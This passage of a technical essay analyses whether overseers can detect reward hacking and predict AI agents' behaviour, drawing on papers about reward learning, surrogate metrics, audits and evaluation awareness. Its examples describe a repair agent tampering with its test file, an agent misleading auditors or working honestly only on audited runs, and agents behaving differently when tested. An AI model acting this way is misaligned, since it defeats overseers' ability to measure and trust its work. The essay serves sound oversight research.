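If overseers still cannot measure the cross-world quantity, they can choose a definition that avoids it. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) argues that researchers can express the idea behind natural direct effects without counterfactuals. The paper defines the quantity of interest by combining mechanisms under different treatments, and obtains the mediation formula. It suggests that this casts doubt on the special role of counterfactuals.

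Applied to the repair agent, this would mean taking the test file from a randomly chosen honest run and putting it into an unrelated attacking run. Overseers can always run this experiment when they control the file, but it measures something different from the original incentive. The average score is 1/2 in models A, B and C, the same as for an ordinary attack, so there is no incentive under the new definition even in A and B. In the example with administrator access, the average is 0.6 in both versions. Because the experiment combines files and checksums from different machines, there is an incentive under the new definition even when $L_1 = L_0$, where there is none under the original. The difference matters less for overseers who only want to know what would happen if they replaced the agent's files with typical ones.

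*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) also compares a definition based on averages with one based on causal structure. It studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to earn reward. Such an agent may steer the learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. Each definition describes a property meant to prevent this.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it learns on average. Let $h$ be everything that happens in an episode, and $\bar R_h$ the average reward function the agent learns from it. At every point in the episode, the expected value of $\bar R_h$ must be the same for every policy the agent could follow from then on. This is an experiment-level definition because overseers can have agents follow different policies and compare the averages, although they can't try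 every policy.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only discovering facts about its environment. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment. There must be a fixed rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, so that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but not which reward function corresponds to $\mu$. This definition is structural because it requires a causal diagram with no path from the agent's policy to the reward function.

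Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor, so the child would rather hear "banker".

| What the parents would answer | Unriggable | Uninfluenceable |
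|---|---|---|
| The same as each other, with either answer equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Banker or doctor, each parent independently with equal probability | Yes | No |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | No | No |

When the parents answer independently, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so choosing whom to ask doesn't change the average. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice determines the child's goal, and families with the opposite answers cancel this effect out in the average.

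An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin flip decides whether it plays white or black, and it normally earns reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. It has an incentive to do this, because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because half of all games reward a win by white and half a win by black whether or not the agent reverses the reward. Overseers could detect the manipulation if they recorded the coin flip along with the reward function, but not from the reward function alone.

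Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. The two definitions therefore agree in expectation, though the processes may differ.

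The counterpart can consist entirely of rewards that neither parent had in mind. For example, when the parents answer independently, one counterpart assigns a reward of 14.5 to families where both would say "banker", 5.5 to families where they disagree, and −3.5 to families where both would say "doctor". If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of 14.5 and 5.5 is the original 10. If she says "doctor", the average of −3.5 and 5.5 is the original 1. The child's choice no longer affects the reward function.

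Because the averages are the same, the same behaviour is optimal under both processes. The chess agent would still reverse its reward and lose on purpose under an uninfluenceable counterpart. Designers who make a learning process uninfluenceable therefore also have to check that $P(R \mid \mu)$ assigns each environment the reward function they intend.

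## Whether the proxy's true target can be measured

A randomised trial of an old and a new policy would show whether the proxy has broken down, but only if overseers could measure the true target in the trial, and often they can't. They may have to wait years to learn whether a repair made a program easier to maintain, and a careful review of one repair can cost more than the repair itself. In such cases they have plenty of data on the proxy under both policies, but any data they have on the target comes from the past.

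### When the proxy rises and the target falls

Drug trials often measure a surrogate, such as tumour growth, because the outcome that matters, such as death, takes longer to observe. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. People with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, so the drug received approval. Later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome.

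The paradox doesn't require a bad surrogate. Suppose overseers score a repair agent by the number of checks its programs pass, and every check is honest. Half of the bugs are cosmetic, where each passed check is worth 1 unit to users, and half are security flaws, where each is worth 5. The overseers replace the old agent with a new one:

| Bugs | Checks passed, old agent | Checks passed, new agent | Value, old agent | Value, new agent |
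|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Security | 4 | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

The average score rises by 1 and the average value falls by 1, even though passing another check always makes a program more valuable. This happens because the new agent passes more checks where they add little value and fewer where they add a lot. In the old agent's logs, score and value are perfectly correlated. Overseers could weight the checks correctly if they had recorded the type of bug, but they would have to know that the type mattered.

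A policy can also harm the target by a route that bypasses the proxy. The attack on the test file does this, because it takes time away from the repair. A third possibility is a hidden cause that affects both proxy and target. An example in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) shows that this can mislead overseers even if the new policy affects the target only through the proxy. Let $T$ be 0 for the old agent and 1 for the new one, $S$ the score, $Y$ the target, and $U$ the ease of the bug, which nobody records:

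$$S = T + U, \qquad Y = S + U$$

Under the old agent, $S = U$, so $Y = 2S$ in the logs. An agent that raises the score by 1 raises the target by only 1, because it doesn't make the bugs any easier, but overseers would expect from the logs that the target would rise by 2.

If the second equation is instead $Y = 3U - S$, raising the score does harm. The old logs still show $Y = 2S$, and the new agent's scores are the same as before, but the new agent now lowers the target by 1. Overseers who have past data on both quantities but new data only on the score therefore can't tell whether the target has risen or fallen.

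### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Statisticians have looked for conditions under which a better surrogate guarantees a better outcome. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three, which for the repair agent would be:

1. Under each agent, runs with higher scores are more likely to do well on the target.
2. For every threshold, the new agent's scores exceed it at least as often as the old agent's.
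3. Among runs with the same score, those of the new agent are more likely to do well on the target.

These conditions are enough because we can start with the old agent's runs and change one thing at a time. Raising the scores while keeping the old relation between score and target can only help, by conditions 1 and 2. Then replacing the old relation with the new one can only help, by condition 3. This argument uses condition 1 only for the old agent.

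Overseers can check condition 2 from the scores alone, and condition 1 for the old agent from past data on the target. Both conditions hold in the table of cosmetic and security bugs, but condition 3 fails, because a run that passes four checks was worth 20 under the old agent and is worth 4 under the new one. Overseers could discover this only by measuring the target under the new agent. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that once researchers have measured the target, they can compare the outcomes directly and no longer need the conditions.

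Researchers can instead test the conditions in an earlier study and assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome hasn't changed since. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) relies on similar conditions to borrow information from an earlier study, and calls them "strong untestable assumptions". The conditions are sufficient but not necessary to rule out the paradox, so failing them doesn't prove that it has occurred.

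Hsiao and colleagues suggest asking how much the relation would have to change before the conclusion reversed. They generate many possible relations near the one from the earlier study and calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome under each. In the example with $Y = 2S$, the new agent raises the score by 1, so the old relation predicts a gain of 2. The gain would disappear if runs with the same score had outcomes 2 units lower under the new agent. Overseers can then consider whether such a large change is plausible, but they can't determine this from the data.

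If many past trials measured both the proxy and the target, researchers can estimate how often treatments affected the two in opposite directions. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues report that in 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele considered this the most effective way to assess the risk. Overseers could do the same with past updates to an agent. The estimate would be less reliable for an update produced by training hard on the proxy, because such training selects for changes that raise the proxy, even if they do nothing for the target.

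### How far a past correlation reaches

A past correlation is more useful if the new policy stays close to the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward that depends on the proxy's correlation with it and on how far the policy has moved. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a related bound by finding the worst true reward that fits the correlation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the old policy, let $r$ be their correlation, and suppose the new policy raises the proxy by $p$. The true reward then changes by at least

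$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It is 0 if they behave identically. The first term is the gain from the part of the true reward that moves with the proxy. The second is the most that the rest of the true reward could lose.

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 5, it could fall by 0.4.

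The bound holds only if the new policy does nothing that the old policy never did. A correlation measured under the old policy gives no information about the true reward in situations that policy never visited, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. For example, the bound does not apply if the new policy attacks the test file and the old one never did.

Overseers also need to know $r$, which they can't calculate without some data on the target. Liu and colleagues write that $r$ may be possible to estimate only approximately, and that nobody has a principled method for choosing it. They tried several values in each of five simulated environments and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

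That earlier method penalises a policy for moving away from the base policy. In a traffic simulation, the base policy earned a true reward of about −2,280. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −57,380, while training with the best penalty raised it to −1,150. So staying close to a known policy can work well, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, and that reward is rarely available outside a simulator.

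Another approach is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, optimising the repaired proxy can't produce a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. The repair relies on feedback that provides further information about the target.

### Designing a score that rewards improvement

Overseers who can't measure the target might still hope to design a score that leads agents to improve it. Miller, Milli and Hardt show in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that this requires causal knowledge. They consider a company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source software, which leads applicants to contribute more. If contributing makes them better engineers, the score has caused improvement. If better engineers merely tend to contribute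 more, the extra work raises applicants' scores without raising their skill, which is gaming.

In the formal definition, the improvement that a score $f$ brings about is the change in the average target once everyone has adapted to it:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after adapting to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The score incentivises improvement if $I(f)$ is positive and gaming otherwise. The same distinction applies to agents that repair programs. Overseers may notice that well-documented repairs are usually correct, but rewarding documentation will help only if writing it makes the agent understand the program better.

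Scoring something that doesn't cause the target can still improve the target. A test report is an effect of a repair, but agents rewarded for good reports will repair programs if that is the easiest way to get good reports. Overseers therefore need to know how hard each change is for the agent as well as what it causes.

The main theorem is a reduction showing that anyone with a general method for designing scores that cause improvement could use it to discover the direction of cause and effect. For example, if we knew that documentation and correctness were directly linked, but not which affects the other, we could use the method to find out.

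1. Make correctness the target. Let the score depend on everything else, including a record of the original documentation.
2. Specify agents that can change the documentation for free, but would have to pay more than any score is worth to change anything else.
3. Ask the method for a score that makes these agents improve correctness.
4. If documentation affects correctness, some change to the documentation raises average correctness. A score that pays 1 for exactly that change and 0 for anything else would make agents carry it out. A solution exists, so the method must return one.
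5. If correctness affects documentation, changing the documentation can't affect correctness. No score can work, so the method must report failure.

The method's answer reveals the direction of the arrow, so repeating the procedure for every linked pair reveals every arrow's direction. Observational data usually can't determine these directions, so a method that always succeeds must use an experiment or some other source of causal knowledge.

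Step 4 assumes that whenever one variable affects another, some change to the first raises the average of the second. Miller and colleagues prove this for a large class of models in which each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails if, for instance, more documentation makes some repairs better and others worse by the same amount, so that average repair quality never changes.

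Miller and colleagues stress that they haven't proved good incentives impossible. Causal knowledge is often obtainable, and later papers they cite use agents' reactions to a score as experiments. The theorem also concerns methods that work on every problem, so overseers might still choose a good score by luck, but they would have to measure the target to know whether they had.

### Finding out who games most

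The United States government pays health insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, and some insurers report diagnoses that their patients don't have. This costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year, according to *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024). The paper asks whether the government could identify the worst offenders without knowing patients' true conditions.

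In their model, a share $d^*_p$ of insurer $p$'s patients really have a condition. The insurer reports whatever share $d$ maximises

$$R(d) - \lambda_p\, c(d - d^*_p)$$

where $R$ is the payout, $c$ is the cost of exaggerating, and $\lambda_p$ measures how strongly that cost deters the insurer. A lower $\lambda_p$ means more willingness to game. If the payout equals $d$ and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, the insurer exaggerates until another unit of payout costs as much as it brings in, at $d = d^*_p + 1/(2\lambda_p)$.

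The government sees only the sum, so a reported rate of 10% could come from a true rate of 5% and a $\lambda$ of 10, or from a true rate of 9% and a $\lambda$ of 50. Since the true rate can't be negative, $\lambda$ must be at least 5, but it has no upper limit, so it is only partially identifiable.

Ranking insurers by these lower limits can accuse the wrong one:

| Insurer | True rate | $\lambda$ | Reported rate | Lower limit on $\lambda$ |
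|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| Second | 12% | 30 | 13.7% | 3.7 |

The second insurer looks more willing to game because its patients are sicker. But if it had insured the first insurer's patients, it would have reported 6.7%, compared with the first insurer's 10%. Chang and colleagues prove that, for the same patients, the insurer with the lower $\lambda$ always reports the higher rate. The government can therefore rank insurers by estimating how reported diagnoses would change if patients switched insurer. The data can determine the effect of this intervention even though they cannot determine each $\lambda$.

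The ranking depends on several assumptions. All insurers must face the same payout and cost functions. Payouts must rise with the reported rate, but not at an increasing rate, while the cost of exaggeration must rise at an increasing rate. The data must include every patient characteristic that affects both the choice of insurer and the diagnosis, and every kind of patient must have some chance of being with each insurer. Any remaining difference between insurers must be due to gaming. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption ignores differences in the quality of care.

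Overseers of repair agents could easily satisfy the assumptions about patients by giving every agent the same bugs. The last assumption would be harder to defend, because one agent may pass more often by repairing programs better. A ranking by pass rate would then reflect both skill and tampering.

Chang and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data with 20 agents and 500 observations for each. When the agents served very different populations, seven audits caught an average of 86% of the five worst offenders if guided by the best causal method, compared with 52% if guided by a standard method for detecting unusual data. When the populations differed most, ranking agents by payout did worse than choosing them at random. When the populations did not differ, the causal method had no advantage. The simulation satisfied all the causal assumptions by design, so it tested how well the methods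 estimate the ranking but not whether the assumptions are realistic.

They also ranked US states using the records of 37,893 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. States ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit healthcare providers, a suspected cause of exaggerated diagnoses. This evidence is weak because the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the researchers compared the ranking with 104 statistics, so they could expect about five to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

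### Artefacts in reward models

Sometimes the proxy is itself a trained model. To build a reward model for a chatbot, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, over many pairs, and train a model to predict the choice. People may prefer a response because it answers the question better or because of an artefact, such as its length or use of bold type. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove that ordinary preference data can't always show whether an artefact matters.

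Their proof uses an extreme case in which quality and the artefact always rise together. Suppose every response that is one unit better is also one unit longer. People who give quality a weight of 2 and ignore length then make the same choices as people who give each a weight of 1. No number of such comparisons can distinguish the two groups, but a chatbot trained to please the second could gain by padding its responses. Real data are less extreme. In the training data for *RRM*, the preferred response was longer in about 60% of pairs, so some comparisons do separate length from quality. Separating quality from an artefact is harder when nobody thought to measure the artefact.

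The proposed remedy is to add pairs that mix responses from different prompts. A response written for the prompt beats one that wasn't, and two responses written for other prompts tie. A long irrelevant response therefore ties with a short irrelevant one, so the model can't improve its predictions for such pairs by using length.

Using a rule to relabel the data changes what the model learns without revealing what people prefer. The rule is based on the assumption that artefacts shouldn't count, so it would produce the same ties even if people valued longer answers for a good reason. To find out whether length influences people, researchers would have to vary a response's length while keeping its content the same, and ask people to choose again.

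The new pairs helped in practice. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although it fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning questions. A chatbot trained with the new reward model wrote responses averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. On a benchmark that corrects for length, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33% to 52%.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, work on reward models that score each step of a mathematical argument. One such model gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They attribute errors like this to features of style that influenced the scores in the training data. Their method has three stages:

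1. Train a second network to break the reward model's internal activity into separate features.
2. Compare steps that people have labelled as normal with steps labelled as reward hacking, and find the features that differ.
3. Score each step as if those features were present and as if they were absent, and average the results.

The third stage applies a standard formula for removing the influence of a common cause $Z$:

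$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z=z]\,P(Z=z)$$

Song and colleagues report that the adjustment reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. The formula gives the true effect only if $Z$ includes every common cause. It also needs data on the same argument with and without each feature. If the wording of an argument determines its style, no such data exist, and the adjusted score depends on how the model extrapolates. The method also starts with labels from people who know which steps are wrong, and overseers may lack such labels outside mathematics.

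### Auditing the target

Overseers can avoid most of these assumptions if they have the resources to measure the target in some runs. They choose runs of the new policy at random and determine whether each bug is really fixed. The share of fixed bugs in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the share in all runs, no matter how the proxy relates to the target.

In the earlier batch of hard bugs, the attack raised the pass rate but lowered real fixes from 60% to 50%. If overseers audited 400 runs of each policy, they could typically estimate the change in real fixes to within about 7 percentage points. That would usually be enough to show that real fixes had fallen while the pass rate rose.

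The scores can reduce the number of audits needed. Hsiao and colleagues describe prediction-powered inference, which predicts the outcome of every case and uses a measured sample to correct the average error. If 95% of all runs pass, and the pass rate in the audited runs is 45 percentage points higher than the rate of real fixes, the corrected estimate of the rate of real fixes is 50%. The method reduces the number of audits only if the score predicts the target reasonably well. The audited runs must also come from the new policy, since the error may have been much smaller under the old one.

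An audit covers only the policy and the kinds of bugs that the overseers sampled, and further training can make it outdated. It can also miss rare disasters, such as a run that deletes a customer's database.

More audits won't help if the agent can mislead the auditors. Suppose the auditors rely on the agent's explanation of each repair and accept four out of five false repairs. If the agent really fixes 50% of the bugs, the audited rate will be about 90%, and a larger sample will only make the overseers more confident in that figure. If the overseers instead knew that at most 10% of the verdicts were wrong, they could conclude from an audited rate of 90% that the true rate was between 80% and 100%. As with decoupled feedback, this limit on errors has to come from knowledge about the auditors.

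The agent might also influence which runs the overseers examine. If they audit a tenth of all runs and find that 90% of those are good, but can't trust the selection, the share of good runs overall could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. An agent that can tell in advance which runs will be audited could work honestly only in those. Overseers can make this harder by choosing the sample after the runs have finished, with a random number the agent can't access.

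Using audit results in training creates a further problem, because the agent then learns to satisfy the auditors. In their chatbot experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They didn't train a chatbot on the larger model because they had found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. Overseers who reward an agent for passing audits therefore need a separate measure of the target that they don't use in training.

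## Whether behaviour under test reveals goals and predicts deployment

Even if overseers can measure everything that happens in their tests, they still have to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. People often do this by inferring the agent's goal. If an agent worked honestly in tests because it wants working programs, it should also work honestly for a customer, but if it did so because that was the easiest way to pass, it may stop when it finds an easier way.

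### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The difficulty is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose the repair agent has only ever worked with a locked test file and has always repaired the program honestly. Its behaviour is optimal under all of these rewards:

- 1 for each working program
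- 1 for each pass, whether or not the program works
- 10 for each pass
- 1 for each pass, plus 0.2 for reproducing the bug, which the agent has to pay back at the end of the run
- 0 whatever happens, because every behaviour is then optimal

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying the reward by ten or granting part of it temporarily doesn't change what the agent should do in any environment. But an agent whose goal is to write working programs will behave differently from one whose goal is to pass the tests once they can edit the test file.

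Overseers can distinguish those two by testing the agent with a writable file. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behaviour in several environments. Each new environment rules out some candidate reward functions, but those that remain may differ only in environments nobody has tried.

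Testing in more environments also helps only if overseers assume something about how well the agent plans. An agent that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward, in every environment. The second agent is far-fetched, but a more ordinary case causes the same problem. An agent that wants passes but plans too poorly to find the attack behaves like one that wants working programs, and the difference may appear only when a more capable version replaces it.

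An agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs. It may want passes but leave a writable file alone because it believes a protected copy determines the score. Højmark and colleagues' experiments address this by changing what a model believes about its grader, but they measure its response only on the tasks they include.

### Predicting choices after a known change

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) first simplify the problem by assuming that overseers know what the agent is trying to maximise. They then ask how far its behaviour in one environment determines its choices in another.

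They describe the agent as if it used a structural causal model of its surroundings, which they call its world model. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility $Y$, between 0 and 1, according to that model. The agent is *grounded* in its training environment if the world model correctly predicts what each decision leads to there:

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d$$

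$V$ stands for all the variables, $\hat P$ for the agent's beliefs and $P$ for the real probabilities. Grounding may be reasonable for an agent with plenty of reinforcement learning in that environment. Overseers also need data on every decision, so the agent must have tried each one at least sometimes.

Now suppose an intervention sets a variable $Z$ to the value $z$, and the agent knows about it. Bellot and colleagues call the agent "weakly predictable" if overseers can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if they can rule out all but one. Their first theorem uses three numbers from the training data for each decision $d$. In a share $q_d$ of cases, the agent's context was $c$ and $Z$ already equalled $z$. The average utility in those cases was $m_d$. In a share $r_d$ of all cases, $Z$ had some other value. Overseers can rule out a decision $d^*$ in context $c$ if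 and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+r_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}$$

The fraction for $d$ is the lowest expected utility that $d$ could have after the change, under any world model that fits the data. The fraction for $d^*$ is the highest that $d^*$ could have. If the worst case for $d$ is better than the best case for $d^*$, the agent won't choose $d^*$.

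The most important number is $r_d$, because it counts cases where nobody has seen what would have happened if $Z$ had equalled $z$. The formula therefore treats these cases as failures for $d$ and successes for $d^*$. The denominators allow for the possibility that the intervention also changes which cases end up in context $c$. If the agent observes no context, both denominators equal 1.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure, $Z$, also affects the disease. These are the training data, as shares of all patients:

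| Blood pressure | Patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z=1$ | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| $Z=0$ | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Treatment 1 looks better because 60% of patients recover instead of 40%. But suppose a hospital uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to $Z=1$. Nothing changes for the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway. For the other 60%, the data show only how they respond when $Z=0$.

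In the worst case for treatment 1, it would cure none of that 60% and treatment 0 would cure all of them. Treatment 1 would then have a recovery rate of 40% and treatment 0 a rate of 80%, a difference of −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, it would have a rate of 20% and treatment 1 a rate of 100%, a difference of −0.8. Either treatment could be better, so overseers can't rule out either.

Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit the data but lead to opposite decisions. In one, 80% of patients taking the second drug recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In the other, 40% recover with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. The uncertainty is greater if the AI is only approximately grounded. When its beliefs were allowed to differ from the real probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the estimated lower limits fell from −0.4 to −0.55 and from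 −0.8 to −0.88.

The theorem is more useful when training resembled the new environment. Suppose the repair agent's goal is to pass, and it will work for a customer who always runs an integrity check, which fails any run with an altered test file. In training, honest work passed 60% of the runs that had the check, and attacks passed none of them. If 90% of training runs had the check, honest work must pass at least 54% of the customer's runs and attacks can pass at most 10%, so overseers can rule out an attack. If only half of the training runs had the check, honest work might pass as few as 30% and attacks as many as 50%, so overseers can't rule one out. To do so, they would need the check to have been present in more than 62.5% of training runs.

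The range is this wide because runs with the check may differ from other runs in ways nobody recorded. Overseers can narrow it by training the agent in additional environments where they set some of the relevant variables themselves. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such environments gives bounds at least as tight as those from the original environment alone. Assuming that no hidden cause affects both $Z$ and the outcome can also narrow the range.

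They also ask what the agent believes about harm, and define the expected harm of a decision $d$, compared with a default $d_0$, as the probability that $d$ fails where $d_0$ would have succeeded. This has the same form as the probability of necessity and sufficiency, so grounding puts the same bounds on it but doesn't determine it. For the hard bugs, honest work fixes 60% and an attack fixes 50%, so a grounded agent must believe that for between 10% and 50% of these bugs, honest work would succeed and an attack would fail. One version of the paper prints a different formula, which bounds the probability that both decisions succeed. When both always succeed, that formula gives a harm of 1, although the harm is 0.

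### When the change or the goal is unknown

Overseers often know that deployment will differ from training without knowing how the agent expects it to differ. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some mechanism has changed, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The difference in expected utility between any two decisions could be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the data. For example, if the repair agent learns that customers use a different scoring system, overseers can't tell from its training record whether it expects altered files to pass under that system.

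Partial information about the new environment may not be enough. In another version of the medical example, the AI will treat older patients, 90% of whom have $Z=1$, but overseers don't know what causes the difference. For patients with $Z=1$, the bounds allow treatment 1 to be worse by up to 0.55 and treatment 0 to be worse by up to 1.

So far, the overseers have known the agent's goal. Suppose instead that the medical AI has developed its own idea of health, $Y^*$, which differs from the measured recovery $Y$. Without an assumption linking the two, the range is again −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever a patient recovers by the official measure, the AI also counts the patient as healthy with probability at least $\alpha$. The lower limits become

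$$\alpha P_{d_1}(Z=1,Y=1) - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha P_{d_0}(Z=1,Y=1) - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, they are −0.64 and −0.82. Neither can be above zero, because $\alpha$ and the probabilities are at most 1. So this assumption alone cannot rule out a decision, even if $\alpha$ is exactly 1, since the AI might also be satisfied with patients who don't recover.

Overseers must also assume that measured failures usually count as failures for the agent. For the customer with the integrity check, suppose that 90% of training runs had the check and that both links hold at least 90% of the time. Honest work would then satisfy the agent's goal in at least 49% of the customer's runs and an attack in at most 19%, so overseers could again rule out an attack.

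These links have to hold only in the training environment, so overseers don't need to know how $Y$ and $Y^*$ are related in deployment. But they can't measure the links even there, because $Y^*$ isn't in the data. If every pass in the repair agent's record came from a real repair, the record provides no evidence about whether a false pass would also satisfy the agent. Overseers could ask the agent, but Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because an AI system may not do what it says it would do.

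### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Much of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the agent's world model. Richens and colleagues show that overseers can extract an accurate model of the environment from the behaviour of a sufficiently competent agent.

Their agent acts to achieve the goals it is given. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must satisfy a regret bound, meaning that for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state must be reachable from every other. The next state must depend only on the current state and action, under rules that never change.

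Let $P$ be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. If $n$ is greater than 1, overseers can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which option it pursues. For example, overseers could ask it to try writing to a file 100 times and to choose at the start whether to aim for at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A competent agent picks the likelier result, so if it switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 30, each attempt probably succeeds about 30% of the time.

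Longer goals give better estimates. If the true probability is 30% and the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 9 percentage points for goals with 101 sub-goals and less than 1 point for goals with 10,001. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at goals it must achieve with its next action, its behaviour need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

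The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied a useful regret bound. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which fell as the agents became better at long goals. The theorem's conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

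For overseers who want to predict tampering, the guarantee has gaps. It is weak for rare events. If a lock fails once in 10,000 attempts, even an optimal agent's implied estimate could be off by 14 times the true probability when its goals are made up of 101 sub-goals. The guarantee also covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, but a repair agent usually can't see how its work will be scored.

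Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment, but they do not prove that the agent plans with it. The agent might have learned a separate response to each kind of goal. Overseers who predict the agent's next choice by planning with the recovered model are assuming that the agent plans in a similar way.

The recovered model also doesn't solve the medical example. The AI in that example already predicts the effect of each treatment correctly, and overseers know those effects, but they don't know what the AI expects after an intervention on blood pressure. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables affects the other, but it may need that knowledge when the environment changes.

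Finally, the method infers the agent's world model from its behaviour and a known goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a known world model. If overseers doubt that the agent is pursuing the goals they give it, they don't have a secure starting point for either method.

### Agents that look the same in every test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers agents that may behave differently when tested. An agent shows evaluation awareness in this sense if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being tested, such as the wording of a task. The agent doesn't have to recognise that the signal indicates a test. It might simply have learned a habit that works only on inputs resembling the test.

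The main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Overseers observe behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The possible agents include some whose behaviour depends on such signals.
3. Two of the possible agents behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others.

Those two agents choose each action with the same probability in every tested situation, so they produce the same distribution of results. No analysis of those results can tell the agents apart, and running the same tests more often doesn't help.

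The third assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result rather than a universal impossibility. The theorem doesn't establish that any particular model would behave differently after its tests. It does show that overseers must add either tests in different situations or a reason to exclude one of the two agents.

In a small grid example, agents have to cross a bridge over lava, and the bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts. One agent avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails, a second depends on them to find its way, and a third takes risky shortcuts when few are present. All three cross safely in the tests, but they behave differently in deployment, where guardrails are present only half the time.

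Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how large such differences can be. Let $R$ be whether the agent is in a test or in deployment, with both equally likely, and let $Z$ now be everything the agent can observe. The largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any action is at most

$$\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

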